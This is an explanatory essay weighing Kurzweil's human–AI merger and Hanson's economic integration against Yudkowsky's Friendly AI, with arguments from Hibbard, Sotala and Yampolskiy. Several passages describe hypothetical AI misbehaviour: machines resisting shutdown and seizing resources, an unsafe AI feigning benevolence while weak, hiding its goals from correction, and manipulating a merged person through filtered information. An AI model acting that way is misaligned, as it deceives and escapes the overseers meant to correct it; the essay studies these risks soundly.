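# Human–AI merger and economic integration as substitutes for designing AI values

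## Friendly AI and what could replace it

Human–AI merger and economic integration are two proposals for how humans might live safely with machines far more intelligent than they are. Under merger, human brains and machine intelligence join into one mind, and the machines have human values because they are partly human. Under economic integration, humans and machines share a system of law, trade and property rights, which protects the humans whatever goals the machines have. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merger, and the economist Robin Hanson argued for integration. Both disagreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that such a machine would be safe only if people designed its values to be safe.

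Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

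The argument for expecting superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that is better than humans at every intellectual activity would therefore be better at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and so on. Chalmers divided this process into three stages: AI that matches an average human, AI that exceeds every human, and superintelligence. He argued that each stage follows "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or loss of interest stops the work. He allowed decades for each of the last two stages, so his conclusion does not require a sudden jump. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, which is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes many years.

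"Friendly AI" has had two slightly different definitions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) introduced the term to describe how an AI behaves. An AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world was Friendly if its actions benefited humans and did not harm them, whatever its internal mechanism. By the end of the decade, the emphasis had shifted to motives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the machine improves itself.

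"Designed values", in this sense, covers any values a machine learns through a process that somebody built for that purpose. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were too complicated to type in as a list of rules, and suggested that a machine might learn them by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains. They also did not want to fix today's morality in place, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

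### Why values seemed to need designing

Early alignment researchers worked on safe AI values from about 2000 to 2015, mostly at the Singularity Institute. They reached their view in three steps.

Proponents of Friendly AI began by arguing that a machine has a reason to gather resources and protect itself, whatever its goal. A machine that aims to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, makes more of them with more energy and metal, and fewer if someone switches it off. Much the same is true of a machine that aims to prove theorems or win at chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies "drives" and held that they appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

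Humans depend on energy and matter that machines could also use. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined machines that, without hating people, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because this serves their goals better than keeping people alive does. They added that an unsafe machine might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it achieved its goal. If so, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good motives.

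Not everyone saw a danger here. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, cite Whitby's view that such machines would have no particular motive to act against humans. They found the idea appealing but answered that a machine without any such motive can still do harm by acquiring resources. This seems a fair answer, and the argument has won some assent outside the Institute. When Econlib (2016) published the economist Bryan Caplan's replies to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, Caplan's whole reply to the passage on paperclip maximisers was "Agree." Omohundro's qualification, however, leaves room for more than the careful design he had in mind to counteract the drives. An outside penalty also changes which actions serve a goal, and an economist will think of that first.

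The resource problem would be much smaller if intelligence brought human values with it, but early alignment researchers thought it did not. They claimed that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including goals that humans would find worthless, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that a machine could understand human values without sharing them, just as people often understand each other's values perfectly well and still disagree. MIRI argued further that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so nobody should expect a superintelligence to have human-like motives by default. The one exception was whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy a human mind into software to create an "upload".

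Orthogonality alone does not show that the machines people build will have bad goals. It is a claim about which minds are possible, and engineers do not pick minds at random. They try to build machines that do what people want. Advocates of friendly AI replied that trying is not enough, because simple descriptions of what people want go wrong when something very powerful acts on them. MIRI gave the example of a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which might find it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If its designers forbid harm and define harm as pain, it can rewire people to feel no pain. Even a nearly complete set of values might not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy retell Yudkowsky's example of a machine that has most human values but does not value novelty, and so fills the solar system with minds that repeat a single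 excellent experience for ever. The argument depends heavily on the idea that getting values almost right is about as bad as getting them very wrong, which is a much stronger claim than orthogonality.

The last step of the argument is meant to rule out correcting mistakes afterwards. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained it with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. By the same reasoning, a machine that can foresee the results of rewriting itself will usually keep its goals, because a version with different goals would serve the present ones less well. It would keep wrong goals as readily as right ones, so a mistake in the original goals could be very harmful.

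Yudkowsky thought they would probably be wrong. In the default case he sketched in *What I Think, If Not Why*, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Some of its changes make it more capable but also shift its values, an effect known as value drift. Then it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its goals, and the values it has at that moment become permanent. A Friendly AI would need techniques that could preserve its values through a billion successive modifications.

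People dispute how much this step depends on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that AI might reach superintelligence before anyone could develop adequate safety measures, though they conceded that the speed of takeoff was hard to estimate and that diminishing returns would tend to slow it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff of two years would support the core argument as well as one of a week. A takeoff of several decades would support it less well, since people would have many chances to notice and correct errors while the machines were still weak. Even then, a machine that hid its goals would escape some of the correction.

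### Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Hanson

The people in this argument knew one another. Kurzweil had become rich and well known as an inventor and had received the US National Medal of Technology. According to the publisher's biography in his book *The Singularity is Nearer*, his earlier books forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog for a time with Yudkowsky, and they argued there at length about how AI would arrive. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013.

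Their common meeting place was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Institute founded in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The first Summit took place at Stanford that May, and Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Some 600 people attended the second, in San Francisco. The journalist Bailey (2007) heard Yudkowsky divide the field into schools there, as he reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Kurzweil belonged to the school that expects accelerating technological change, while Yudkowsky was concerned with Good's intelligence explosion. Another speaker, J. Storrs Hall, repeated Hanson's remark that humans already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely modern corporations, and are not all dead.

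All three men spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. This dispute came up at a workshop afterwards, though it wasn't the announced subject of any of their talks. According to Hanson, about two dozen experts at the workshop mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values, and he thought they had missed the bigger picture.

### Three ways of not needing Friendly AI

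A substitute for Friendly AI would make the outcome acceptable even if nobody designed the machine's values. It has to deliver roughly what Yudkowsky described in his 2001 definition of Friendly AI, machines whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, without the purpose-built benevolent motives in the 2010 definition.

In a reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares the gains from trading with the world economy to the gains from a world economy devoted to pleasing you. The second would obviously be larger, which is a reason to want Friendly AI if one can get it. But trade could be acceptable without being the best outcome, and a person who doubts that Friendly AI is achievable, or who fears what a botched attempt would produce, may reasonably settle for trade.

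Someone who says that Friendly AI is "not needed" may mean that designing an AI's values is unnecessary, infeasible, or the wrong priority. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different support.

If value design is unnecessary, things will go well without it, so at least one of the three steps above must fail. Whitby's view that machines will have no motive to act against humans is one argument for this position. Another, which Sotala and Yampolskiy also record, is that greater intelligence inevitably leads to more moral behaviour. If either view could be established, there would be no problem for a substitute to solve.

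People who claim that value design is infeasible can accept the entire case for Friendly AI. They agree that AI is dangerous but deny that designers can remove the danger. This is mostly Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil (2006) observed that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it meets. Nanotechnology can protect people against engineered viruses, and intelligent technology can protect them against rogue nanotechnology, but people have nothing more intelligent to protect them against a hostile intelligence greater than their own. He therefore proposed making sure that the new intelligence develops inside human bodies and human society, and that this society has good values to pass on. He admitted that the plan was not foolproof and called it the best that people can do. He also partly held that value design is unnecessary, since he expected that the future intelligence "will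 be us", but he offered merger mainly as what is left when technical safeguards fail.

Infeasibility is a strong claim, and Kurzweil's ground for it may not reach as far as he took it. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quoted him as writing that no purely technical strategy is workable because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. Bill Hibbard, an early alignment researcher who worked outside the Institute, answered that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get round them. The Institute in fact agreed with Kurzweil about fences. MIRI expected filters and other constraints added on top of a machine's goals to fail for just his reason. Friendly AI was supposed to be a choice of goals, and showing that a superintelligence can climb any fence does not show that nobody can choose what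 it will want. (It does not show that anybody can, either.)

Hanson mostly claims that other work should take priority over designing AI values, though he can accept that values matter somewhat and that people could influence them. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise him, people should worry chiefly about whether machines are law-abiding enough to respect human property. What the machines want matters less, he argues, if their best way to get it is through exchanges that both sides accept. Progress in value design would not refute this argument. Hanson's critics have to show that the law would break down, or protect people too little, if machines had bad values. Kurzweil's pessimism about safeguards does not help Hanson, because if it is sound, it seems to apply to courts and police at least as much as to programmers.

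### Two tests

Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection to integration is that some machines may never adopt cooperative values, whatever society they live in, so someone has to keep them in line. Humans and narrow AI (systems that do only one kind of task) could not do this forever, because even a slow takeoff ends with very powerful machines. The enforcers would then have to be powerful machines that already have the right values, and building those requires solving the problem that integration was supposed to avoid. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that research should go into building safe AI. Hanson could reply that machines with many different goals might each gain from keeping the law. But the objection still suggests two tests for integration, which also apply to merger.

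A substitute passes the design test if it works without anyone designing a machine's values. It fails if any part of it relies on a machine that somebody had to make benevolent, as a police force of trustworthy AIs would. Schemes that rely on "law-abiding" machines are harder to judge, because the result depends on why the machines obey. Such a scheme passes if they obey because breaking the law would leave them worse off, but fails if their makers gave them respect for law as a goal, since that is also a designed value. For merger, the result depends on where the machine part of the joint mind gets its goals.

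The strength test is whether the substitute works when machines are far stronger than humans. It comes from a rule that Yudkowsky set for Friendly AI in 2001, that no solution may depend on the AI having limited intelligence, because such a solution might work very well for a while and would then fail completely. The test is fair to Hanson because he meant his argument to cover an age in which humans have little left to sell and live off what they own, as if retired. It is less simple to apply to Kurzweil, who expected humans to grow stronger along with the machines. In his case, it applies to people who have not merged and, within a merged mind, to the biological part beside a machine part that keeps growing. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses, but for the long term they preferred teaching machines human values and giving them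 human-like designs.

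## Kurzweil's case for merging with machines

Kurzweil expected humans to merge with machines whether or not this made AI safe. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) is mostly about why he expected the merger and what people would gain from it, such as much longer lives and far greater intelligence. It discusses the danger from AI in a few pages of the eighth chapter, and the argument there depends on his forecast of how AI would arrive.

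### The route to 2045

Kurzweil's forecast starts from his claim that information technology doubles in power about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. In the questions and answers he wrote to accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match all the regions of a human brain, though some estimates were a hundred times lower. Supercomputers at the time managed 10¹⁴. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around the end of the decade, and that much power to cost about $1,000 by 2020. Ten more doublings would make $1,000 worth of computing about a thousand times as powerful as a brain by 2030.

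Kurzweil thought engineers would get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. They would scan it in fine detail, work out how each region processes information, and write programs that do the same. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen regions. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Human-level AI, which he called strong AI, would follow by the end of that decade. Engineers would add the brain's methods to the techniques AI researchers already had, rather than copy a particular person's brain into a supercomputer.

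The merger depends on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. Kurzweil imagined billions of them in the capillaries of the brain, where they would scan it from inside, connect it to other brains over the internet and add to its intelligence. The machine part of a person's mind would double in capability each year while the biological part stayed the same, so he expected the machine part to be the larger one in the 2030s. If the two parts were equal in 2035, for example, the biological part would be about a thousandth of the whole by 2045.

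Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. By then, he thought, machine intelligence would be improving its own design so quickly that unenhanced people could not follow what was happening. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

AI has matched Kurzweil's predicted timing more closely than his predicted method, since nobody reverse-engineered the whole brain first. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, ChatGPT descends from neural network designs of the 1950s and 1960s, and Kurzweil now remarks that an AI has to dumb itself down to pass for a human. The difference in method has some bearing on safety, because there would have been good reason to expect a machine that worked by the brain's own methods to think like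 a person. A machine that learns from human writing may also pick up human habits of thought, but the resemblance would have been less surprising in a machine built the way Kurzweil predicted.

### How merger would make AI safe

Kurzweil's eighth chapter covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he mostly meant strong AI. He recommended antiviral drugs against engineered viruses and an immune system of other nanobots against rogue ones. He also discussed a proposed "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines need codes from a secure central server to copy themselves. He argued that none of these defenses carries over to AI, because such barriers work only on things too stupid to get past them.

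In Kurzweil's questions and answers, the questioner asks what would protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil replies that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner compares this to the story of the universe resting on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil answers that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, which is no comfort unless that civilisation happens to be friendly. He then refers readers to the book for his strategy.

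The strategy appears in two short passages of the chapter, one on protection from "unfriendly" AI and one at the end of his programme for defence. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Strong AI will come out of many different projects.
2. Each step towards it has to win acceptance in an open market.
3. AI will become part of the infrastructure of civilisation, and then part of human bodies and brains.
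4. It will therefore reflect human values, "because it will be us".
5. No purely technical safeguard can do this job, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round the measures of a lesser one.

Kurzweil concluded that people should keep the market for technology open and foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the AI that grows out of that society will share those values.

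Kurzweil had two independent reasons to expect human values in machines. One is that people in a market choose among machines and keep the ones that suit them, which could happen even if nobody ever put a machine in a brain. The other is merger, which doesn't require anyone to choose well because the machine is part of the person. Whether a merged mind would keep human values is a large, separate question, but Kurzweil made "it will be us" easier to defend than it should be. Earlier in the chapter he counts all nonbiological intelligence that derives from human civilisation as human, which would include a machine that killed everyone.

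### The appeal to markets

Kurzweil relies on markets, as Hanson does, but he thinks customers will influence what the machines value, whereas Hanson thinks trade can protect humans from machines whatever the machines value. Kurzweil points out that people discard many technologies for every one they adopt, and he expects the Singularity to arrive through a great many small steps, "each seemingly benign and modest in scope".

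Market demand may not replace value design. If customers want AI that treats them well, companies will try to build it, and they will then be designing its values in the sense early alignment researchers meant. The market pays for this work and perhaps improves it. Demand could replace design only if customers could identify good machines that nobody set out to make good, and Kurzweil gives no reason to expect that.

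Customers also need to notice what is wrong with a product and be able to stop using it. Kurzweil's best evidence that they can is the history of computer viruses. The software industry had almost no regulation, yet defences kept up with attacks well enough to keep the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. But people could clean up an infected computer and carry on. Just before his argument about markets, Kurzweil reports Yudkowsky's view that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its first design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". He does not dispute this or explain how trial and error in a market would cope with it. The word "seemingly" is also a problem, since a machine that was hiding its goals would seem benign too.

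Hibbard thought that Kurzweil applied his own principle inconsistently. Surely, he wrote, Kurzweil would not have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to the secret government programmes that controlled them. Kurzweil had also just published a newspaper article with the computer scientist Bill Joy against making the genome of the 1918 influenza virus public. Kurzweil distrusted secret AI programmes because he thought other developers would go underground, where dangerous applications would come to dominate. That worry about secrecy is reasonable, but it applies less to the regulations Hibbard was asking for, which a democratic public would have agreed on. Kurzweil accepted that safety regulations would remain appropriate for other technologies.

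### What Kurzweil conceded

Kurzweil admitted that his strategy was not foolproof. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote of the advice to foster good values, and he noted that people do not seem to agree on what human values should be. The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which he assures a friend that strong AI will protect humanity from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil agrees.

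Kurzweil thought Friendly AI proposals like Yudkowsky's were useful for discussion, but that it was infeasible "today" to devise strategies that would "absolutely ensure" that future AI embodied human ethics. He was therefore holding Friendly AI to a stricter standard, since he wanted an absolute guarantee from it but only needed merger to be the best option available. He might have replied that merger was coming anyway and so required no extra effort, but that would not be a reason to forgo Friendly AI as an additional precaution.

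Kurzweil's most damaging concession is that human values may later lose their influence. He expects biological and machine intelligence to work together for a time, while the values of the machines' makers govern how they use their new powers. This period then gives way to a "postbiological era", in which, he wrote, "it is to be hoped" that human values remain influential, but he offers no mechanism for this. The premise that AI is safe because it is inside human bodies and brains stops applying once those are gone, and by then the machines are at their strongest. With yearly doubling, the protection might last only a decade or two.

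### Hibbard on getting round safeguards

Kurzweil's case against Friendly AI rests mainly on his claim that a greater intelligence will always circumvent measures designed by a lesser one. If that claim is wrong, people could try to design safe AI first and then decide whether to merge with it.

Hibbard replies that designers can build a machine with no wish to get round the measures. His reply looks stronger when one applies Kurzweil's claim to Kurzweil's own strategy of raising machines in a tolerant society, which is also an attempt by a lesser intelligence to influence a greater one. If greater intelligences always escape such influence, they will escape this too. Kurzweil presumably thought that a mind does not try to escape its own values. That seems right, but it is equally true of values that engineers gave the mind on purpose. So if the claim counts against Friendly AI, it also counts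 against Kurzweil's alternative. That leaves Kurzweil and Hibbard with a practical disagreement about whether deliberate design or a life among humans is more likely to produce values that people can live with.

Hibbard did not show that anyone knew how to design AI values. He also expected some people to build machines whose values broke the rules, and he wanted to put resources into law-abiding AIs that could help detect and eliminate those machines. He pointed out that this closely resembles Kurzweil's own plan for nanotechnology, in which good nanobots hunt bad ones. Kurzweil thought those defences would be very difficult to build but necessary, and Hibbard saw no reason to treat AI differently.

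AI companies now try to do something like what Hibbard proposed. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements, Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes a written constitution that encourages the company's model, Claude, to think of itself as an ethical and thoughtful person. Sam Altman of OpenAI says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough to keep training because their model is "a nice guy". Altman worries that the methods may not have worked, whereas Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that no such method could work. The people who build the models do not act as if Kurzweil's claim were true, but it was about machines far more intelligent than their makers, so experience with present models cannot settle it.

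### Yudkowsky on prediction and steering

Three years before the book came out, Yudkowsky had made a different complaint in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested on a mailing list that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it, and had reacted with "blank incomprehension" whenever Yudkowsky raised the idea of influencing it.

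Yudkowsky had a theory about why Kurzweil argues against people who tell him that a certain action would improve the chances of a good Singularity. On this theory, Kurzweil wins his argument when an audience believes that the Singularity is inevitable and good. The suggestion implies that things could go badly if nobody takes that action, which sounds to Kurzweil like a hole in his case. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's whole outlook left no room for activism.

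Yudkowsky also thought that Kurzweil had missed what was special about superintelligence. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity wouldn't start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. In Yudkowsky's view, Kurzweil's Singularity was ordinary technological progress with superintelligent machines among its products.

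This is one side's exasperated account of some conversations, and it is partly wrong about the 2005 book. Kurzweil wrote there that society was in a race between destructive and defensive technologies and could not be sure of averting all misuse. He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year for defence against new dangers, and he wanted random blood testing for unknown pathogens and quicker approval of medicines. He even allowed for temporary moratoriums. He would have had no reason to propose any of this if he had thought a good outcome was guaranteed. The questions and answers also describe machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, which is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Moore's Law continuing. However, Kurzweil puts the Singularity about fifteen years after strong AI and does not really explain what holds the machines back in the meantime.

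Kurzweil's views on AI itself had changed much less. By 2005 he knew Yudkowsky's work and summarised it fairly. He recommended more support for research into guiding strong AI safely, increasing as strong AI came closer, which leaves a small place for steering. But Hibbard was puzzled that the section on dangers contains detailed disaster scenarios for viruses and nanobots and none for AI. Kurzweil would probably have given his main advice, to keep markets open and encourage tolerance, even if AI did not exist, and it includes nothing specific for the people who build AI. Yudkowsky's charge was too broad by then, but it was still mostly right about AI.

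### Kurzweil's later views

In 2023 a large group of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a pause in work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He found that criterion too vague to be practical, and he thought those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind those who refused. He believed people could address the signers' safety concerns "in a more tailored way".

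In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article he adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) was more specific about safety. The United States had urged other countries to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and he asked what that would mean once people's own thinking was mostly nonbiological, which he expected by the late 2030s. He argued that people should therefore stop "pinning our hopes on the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and work on making AI systems safe and aligned with human wellbeing. This nearly reverses his 2005 position that mixing humans and machines would make AI safe. By 2024 he saw that mixing as the reason that keeping a human in charge would not be enough, so the AI systems themselves had to be trustworthy.

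He also wrote that people will not be able to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, just as the best Go player in the world could not fully grasp the explanations of a program that played far better. He called one technical method, "eliciting latent knowledge", a promising line of research. It aims to make sure that an AI answers questions with everything relevant that it knows, instead of telling people what it thinks they want to hear. He praised the Asilomar principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference he had attended, and worried that an arms race would lead countries to neglect alignment. These views fit poorly with the old claim that no technical strategy is workable, which the article does not repeat.

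The 2005 argument reappears in a weaker form. Kurzweil now introduces market acceptance as "one hopeful argument", and he still writes that AI will reflect human values because it will be us, though only "in an important sense". He used to base this on AI being embedded in human bodies and brains. Now he says that AI is emerging from a deeply integrated economy and that "we are already a human-machine civilization". This economic argument does not require anyone to merge with machines. His advice about society has changed least. He considers better governance and stronger social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe, ahead of any technical work.

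Other passages of the 2024 book make the market argument harder to accept. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, Kurzweil writes that AI will improve at "stunning rates" once humans no longer take part in developing it, because computers work so much faster than people. It is hard to see how customers could approve each step at that speed. The magazine's reviewer also complains that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of the governments and companies that would pay for the technology. Hibbard raised a similar point in 2005 when he asked "which of us" the machines would be, and answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful at first. Kurzweil has long replied to worries about inequality that information technology halves in price every year, so everyone can soon afford it, but this does little to address worries about who controls the technology.

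Kurzweil still wants merger, but chiefly for other reasons. He calls it "a means to a higher end" and says people with backups of their brains would live longer, appreciate more and act more consistently on their own values. He still expects the Singularity by 2045, with human minds extended "many millions-fold", but his timeline for merger has slipped. In 2005 he wrote of software running in people's bodies and brains in the 2020s. By 2024 he expected brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer, to add to human decision-making only from the 2030s. Meanwhile, AI had, if anything, progressed faster than he forecast. If both trends continue, powerful AI will exist for some years before people merge with it.

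Subsense (2026), a company developing brain–computer interfaces that don't require surgery, announced in September 2026 that Kurzweil had joined it as product and vision advisor. The technology uses nanoparticles that people would snort, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Yudkowsky had predicted in 2002 that Kurzweil would remain only a celebrity spokesperson. Advising a company is at least a step beyond that, although Subsense works on merging humans with machines rather than on AI safety.

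Two months later Fortune printed Kurzweil's answer to whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He replied that humans had already put language and purpose into machines. "It did not come from Mars," he said. "We created that." In his view people have always expanded how they think, and AI continues this. As in 2005, he counted whatever human civilisation makes as human, but this time he drew no conclusion about safety. Fortune put its question about aligning AI with human values to Amodei and Altman, so his silence on alignment doesn't show that he has returned to his older view. His 2024 article is still better evidence of his position, and in it he treats alignment as work that people have to do whether or not they merge with AI.

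## Whether a merged mind would keep human values

Kurzweil's claim that AI will share human values "because it will be us" assumes that a brain passes its values on to the machine it joins. That depends on how the two connect, and people use "merger" for several very different kinds of connection. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes Sam Altman's 2017 view that humans could either fade away after starting digital intelligence or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". The essay also predicts that humans and machines will fuse, but across a complex spectrum rather than in a single event.

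### Four kinds of merger

In the loosest kind of merger, a person uses a computer as a tool, sending it requests through a brain–computer interface instead of typing them into a phone. The person's values stay in the brain, so a dangerous AI is just as dangerous when reached through an implant as through a keyboard.

A closer kind of merger would use an extension with the brain's own basic architecture. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought engineers could in principle build one, and that it would gradually integrate with the original brain. People who became more intelligent this way might stay roughly human-like and keep their values. This is the case most favorable to Kurzweil's view, and he had some reason to expect it in 2005 because he thought AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain.

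Engineers could instead connect a human brain to programs that work nothing like a brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that such programs might substantially change how the original brain works. They thought even smaller differences could produce what the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick called "cyborg values", which differ from ordinary human values. Engineers did not build today's AI by reverse-engineering the brain, so anyone who merged with it now would be joining a system of this kind, unless the AI remained a tool.

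An upload has no separate machine part, because the whole mind runs as software. If the copy is accurate, it starts with the values of the person it came from. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered uploading the most promising form of human enhancement. An upload can take full advantage of faster hardware, while a partly biological mind can only go as fast as its biological part allows. Engineers could also record everything that happens in an uploaded brain and alter any part of it without surgery, which would make its values easier to study but also easier to change.

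### The shrinking human share

Suppose the machine part of a merged mind starts out equal in capacity to the biological part and doubles every year, while the biological part stays the same. After n years, the biological share of total capacity is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). That share falls from a half at the start to about 3% after five years, 0.1% after ten and one millionth after twenty.

Kurzweil has also made a more extreme forecast, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. The biological part would then be a billionth of the whole. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, so if the two parts were equal in 2035, the machine part would have to double about three times a year to reach that ratio by 2045.

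In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second, and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰. If someone added such a device to their brain, only about one part in 10²⁴ of their processing capacity would be biological, the same fraction the formula above gives after eighty years. De Garis wrote that people opposed to building such machines, whom he called Terrans, would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a pure machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute a similar conclusion to de Garis himself, that merging humans with computers is pointless because the hybrid would barely differ from a pure AI.

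They add that Kurzweil once made the same argument, citing *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001), a short piece published four years before *The Singularity Is Near*. It answers Hawking's suggestion that people should keep up with AI through genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers. Kurzweil thought genetic engineering was far too slow. He had recommended direct connection for years, but he wrote that even this would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. Crediting the roboticist Hans Moravec, he added that a hybrid brain would ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological" and its biological portion "pretty trivial". If the machine part doubled every year, it would make up 99.999% of the brain about seventeen years after the two parts were equal.

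So Kurzweil already accepted the arithmetic when he wrote that AI "will be us". But he did not think it made merger pointless, and Sotala and Yampolskiy make him sound closer to de Garis on this point than he was. Kurzweil replied that all this intelligence derives from human intelligence, and that people can shape it to reflect human values "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". Deriving from human intelligence offers little protection, since a badly designed AI would derive from it too. Shaping the intelligence to reflect human values is more useful, but that is what the advocates of Friendly AI wanted to do.

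### Whether a small part can steer a large one

A small share of a merged mind's computing capacity need not mean a small share of the control. The owner of a large company does very little of its thinking but can still decide what the company is for. Similarly, a brain that made up a millionth of a merged mind might set the goals and leave the machine part to work out how to achieve them. This seems to me the natural reply for a defender of merger, since it doesn't require disputing any of the numbers in de Garis's argument.

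A ship turns with its rudder because shipbuilders designed it to and the hull has no goals. Employees follow the owner's instructions because they want to be paid, and the owner can understand enough of their reports to notice when something is wrong. A machine part that makes plans would need an equally good reason to serve the brain. It would have to adopt the person's wishes as its goals, or at least defer to them, and interpret them as the person meant them. It would have to keep doing so even when it could predict the person's decisions and change them by choosing what information to pass on. Building a machine part that behaves this way would still require designing its values, though for one person instead of all humanity.

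Designing for one person may well be easier. A direct connection would provide much better evidence of what the person wants than a keyboard. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that an AI might work out an upload's goals directly from its brain, with the upload correcting it. But better evidence helps only if the AI has a reason to act on what it learns.

The biological part of a merged mind may also be too slow to guide its decisions. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's. If thinking sped up by the same factor, the machine part would do about three years of thinking in each second of biological thought. A merged mind would have to either wait for its biological part, which would make it very slow, or make most of its decisions without it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concluded that people who want to match nonbiological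 systems will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain gradually or by scanning it into a computer. Human values would then survive only if the replacement preserved them.

Merging with a capable tool or an alien system therefore doesn't remove the need to design values, since either is safe only if somebody gave it suitable goals. Merging with a brain-like extension might, if engineers built it only to add intelligence and the person's values spread into it through ordinary learning, though nobody has shown that values would spread this way. Uploading initially seems to avoid the need, because an upload's values come from a person. The remaining objections apply even to uploads and brain-like extensions.

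### Whose values

Hibbard asked "which of us" the machines would be, and expected the wealthy and powerful to decide whether everyone else could join them later. He pointed out that people could also use the argument that "it will be us" to defend unregulated nuclear weapons, because "we" build and control those too.

Hibbard thought that unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition, whether it improved people's brains or worked as a machine for its owners. He expected the differences in intelligence between humans to become greater than those between people and their pets, while the most intelligent kept all their competitive instincts. He thought they would respect other people according to their intelligence, much as people now treat pets. He wanted the public to hear about this and have a choice before it happened.

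Kurzweil's usual answer, that information technology quickly becomes cheap, works only if the first people to merge do not use their lead to keep others out. A better answer is that the designers of Friendly AI also have to decide whose values it should serve. But they can at least try to make a machine care about everybody, whereas merger gives more power to particular people without changing how much they care about others.

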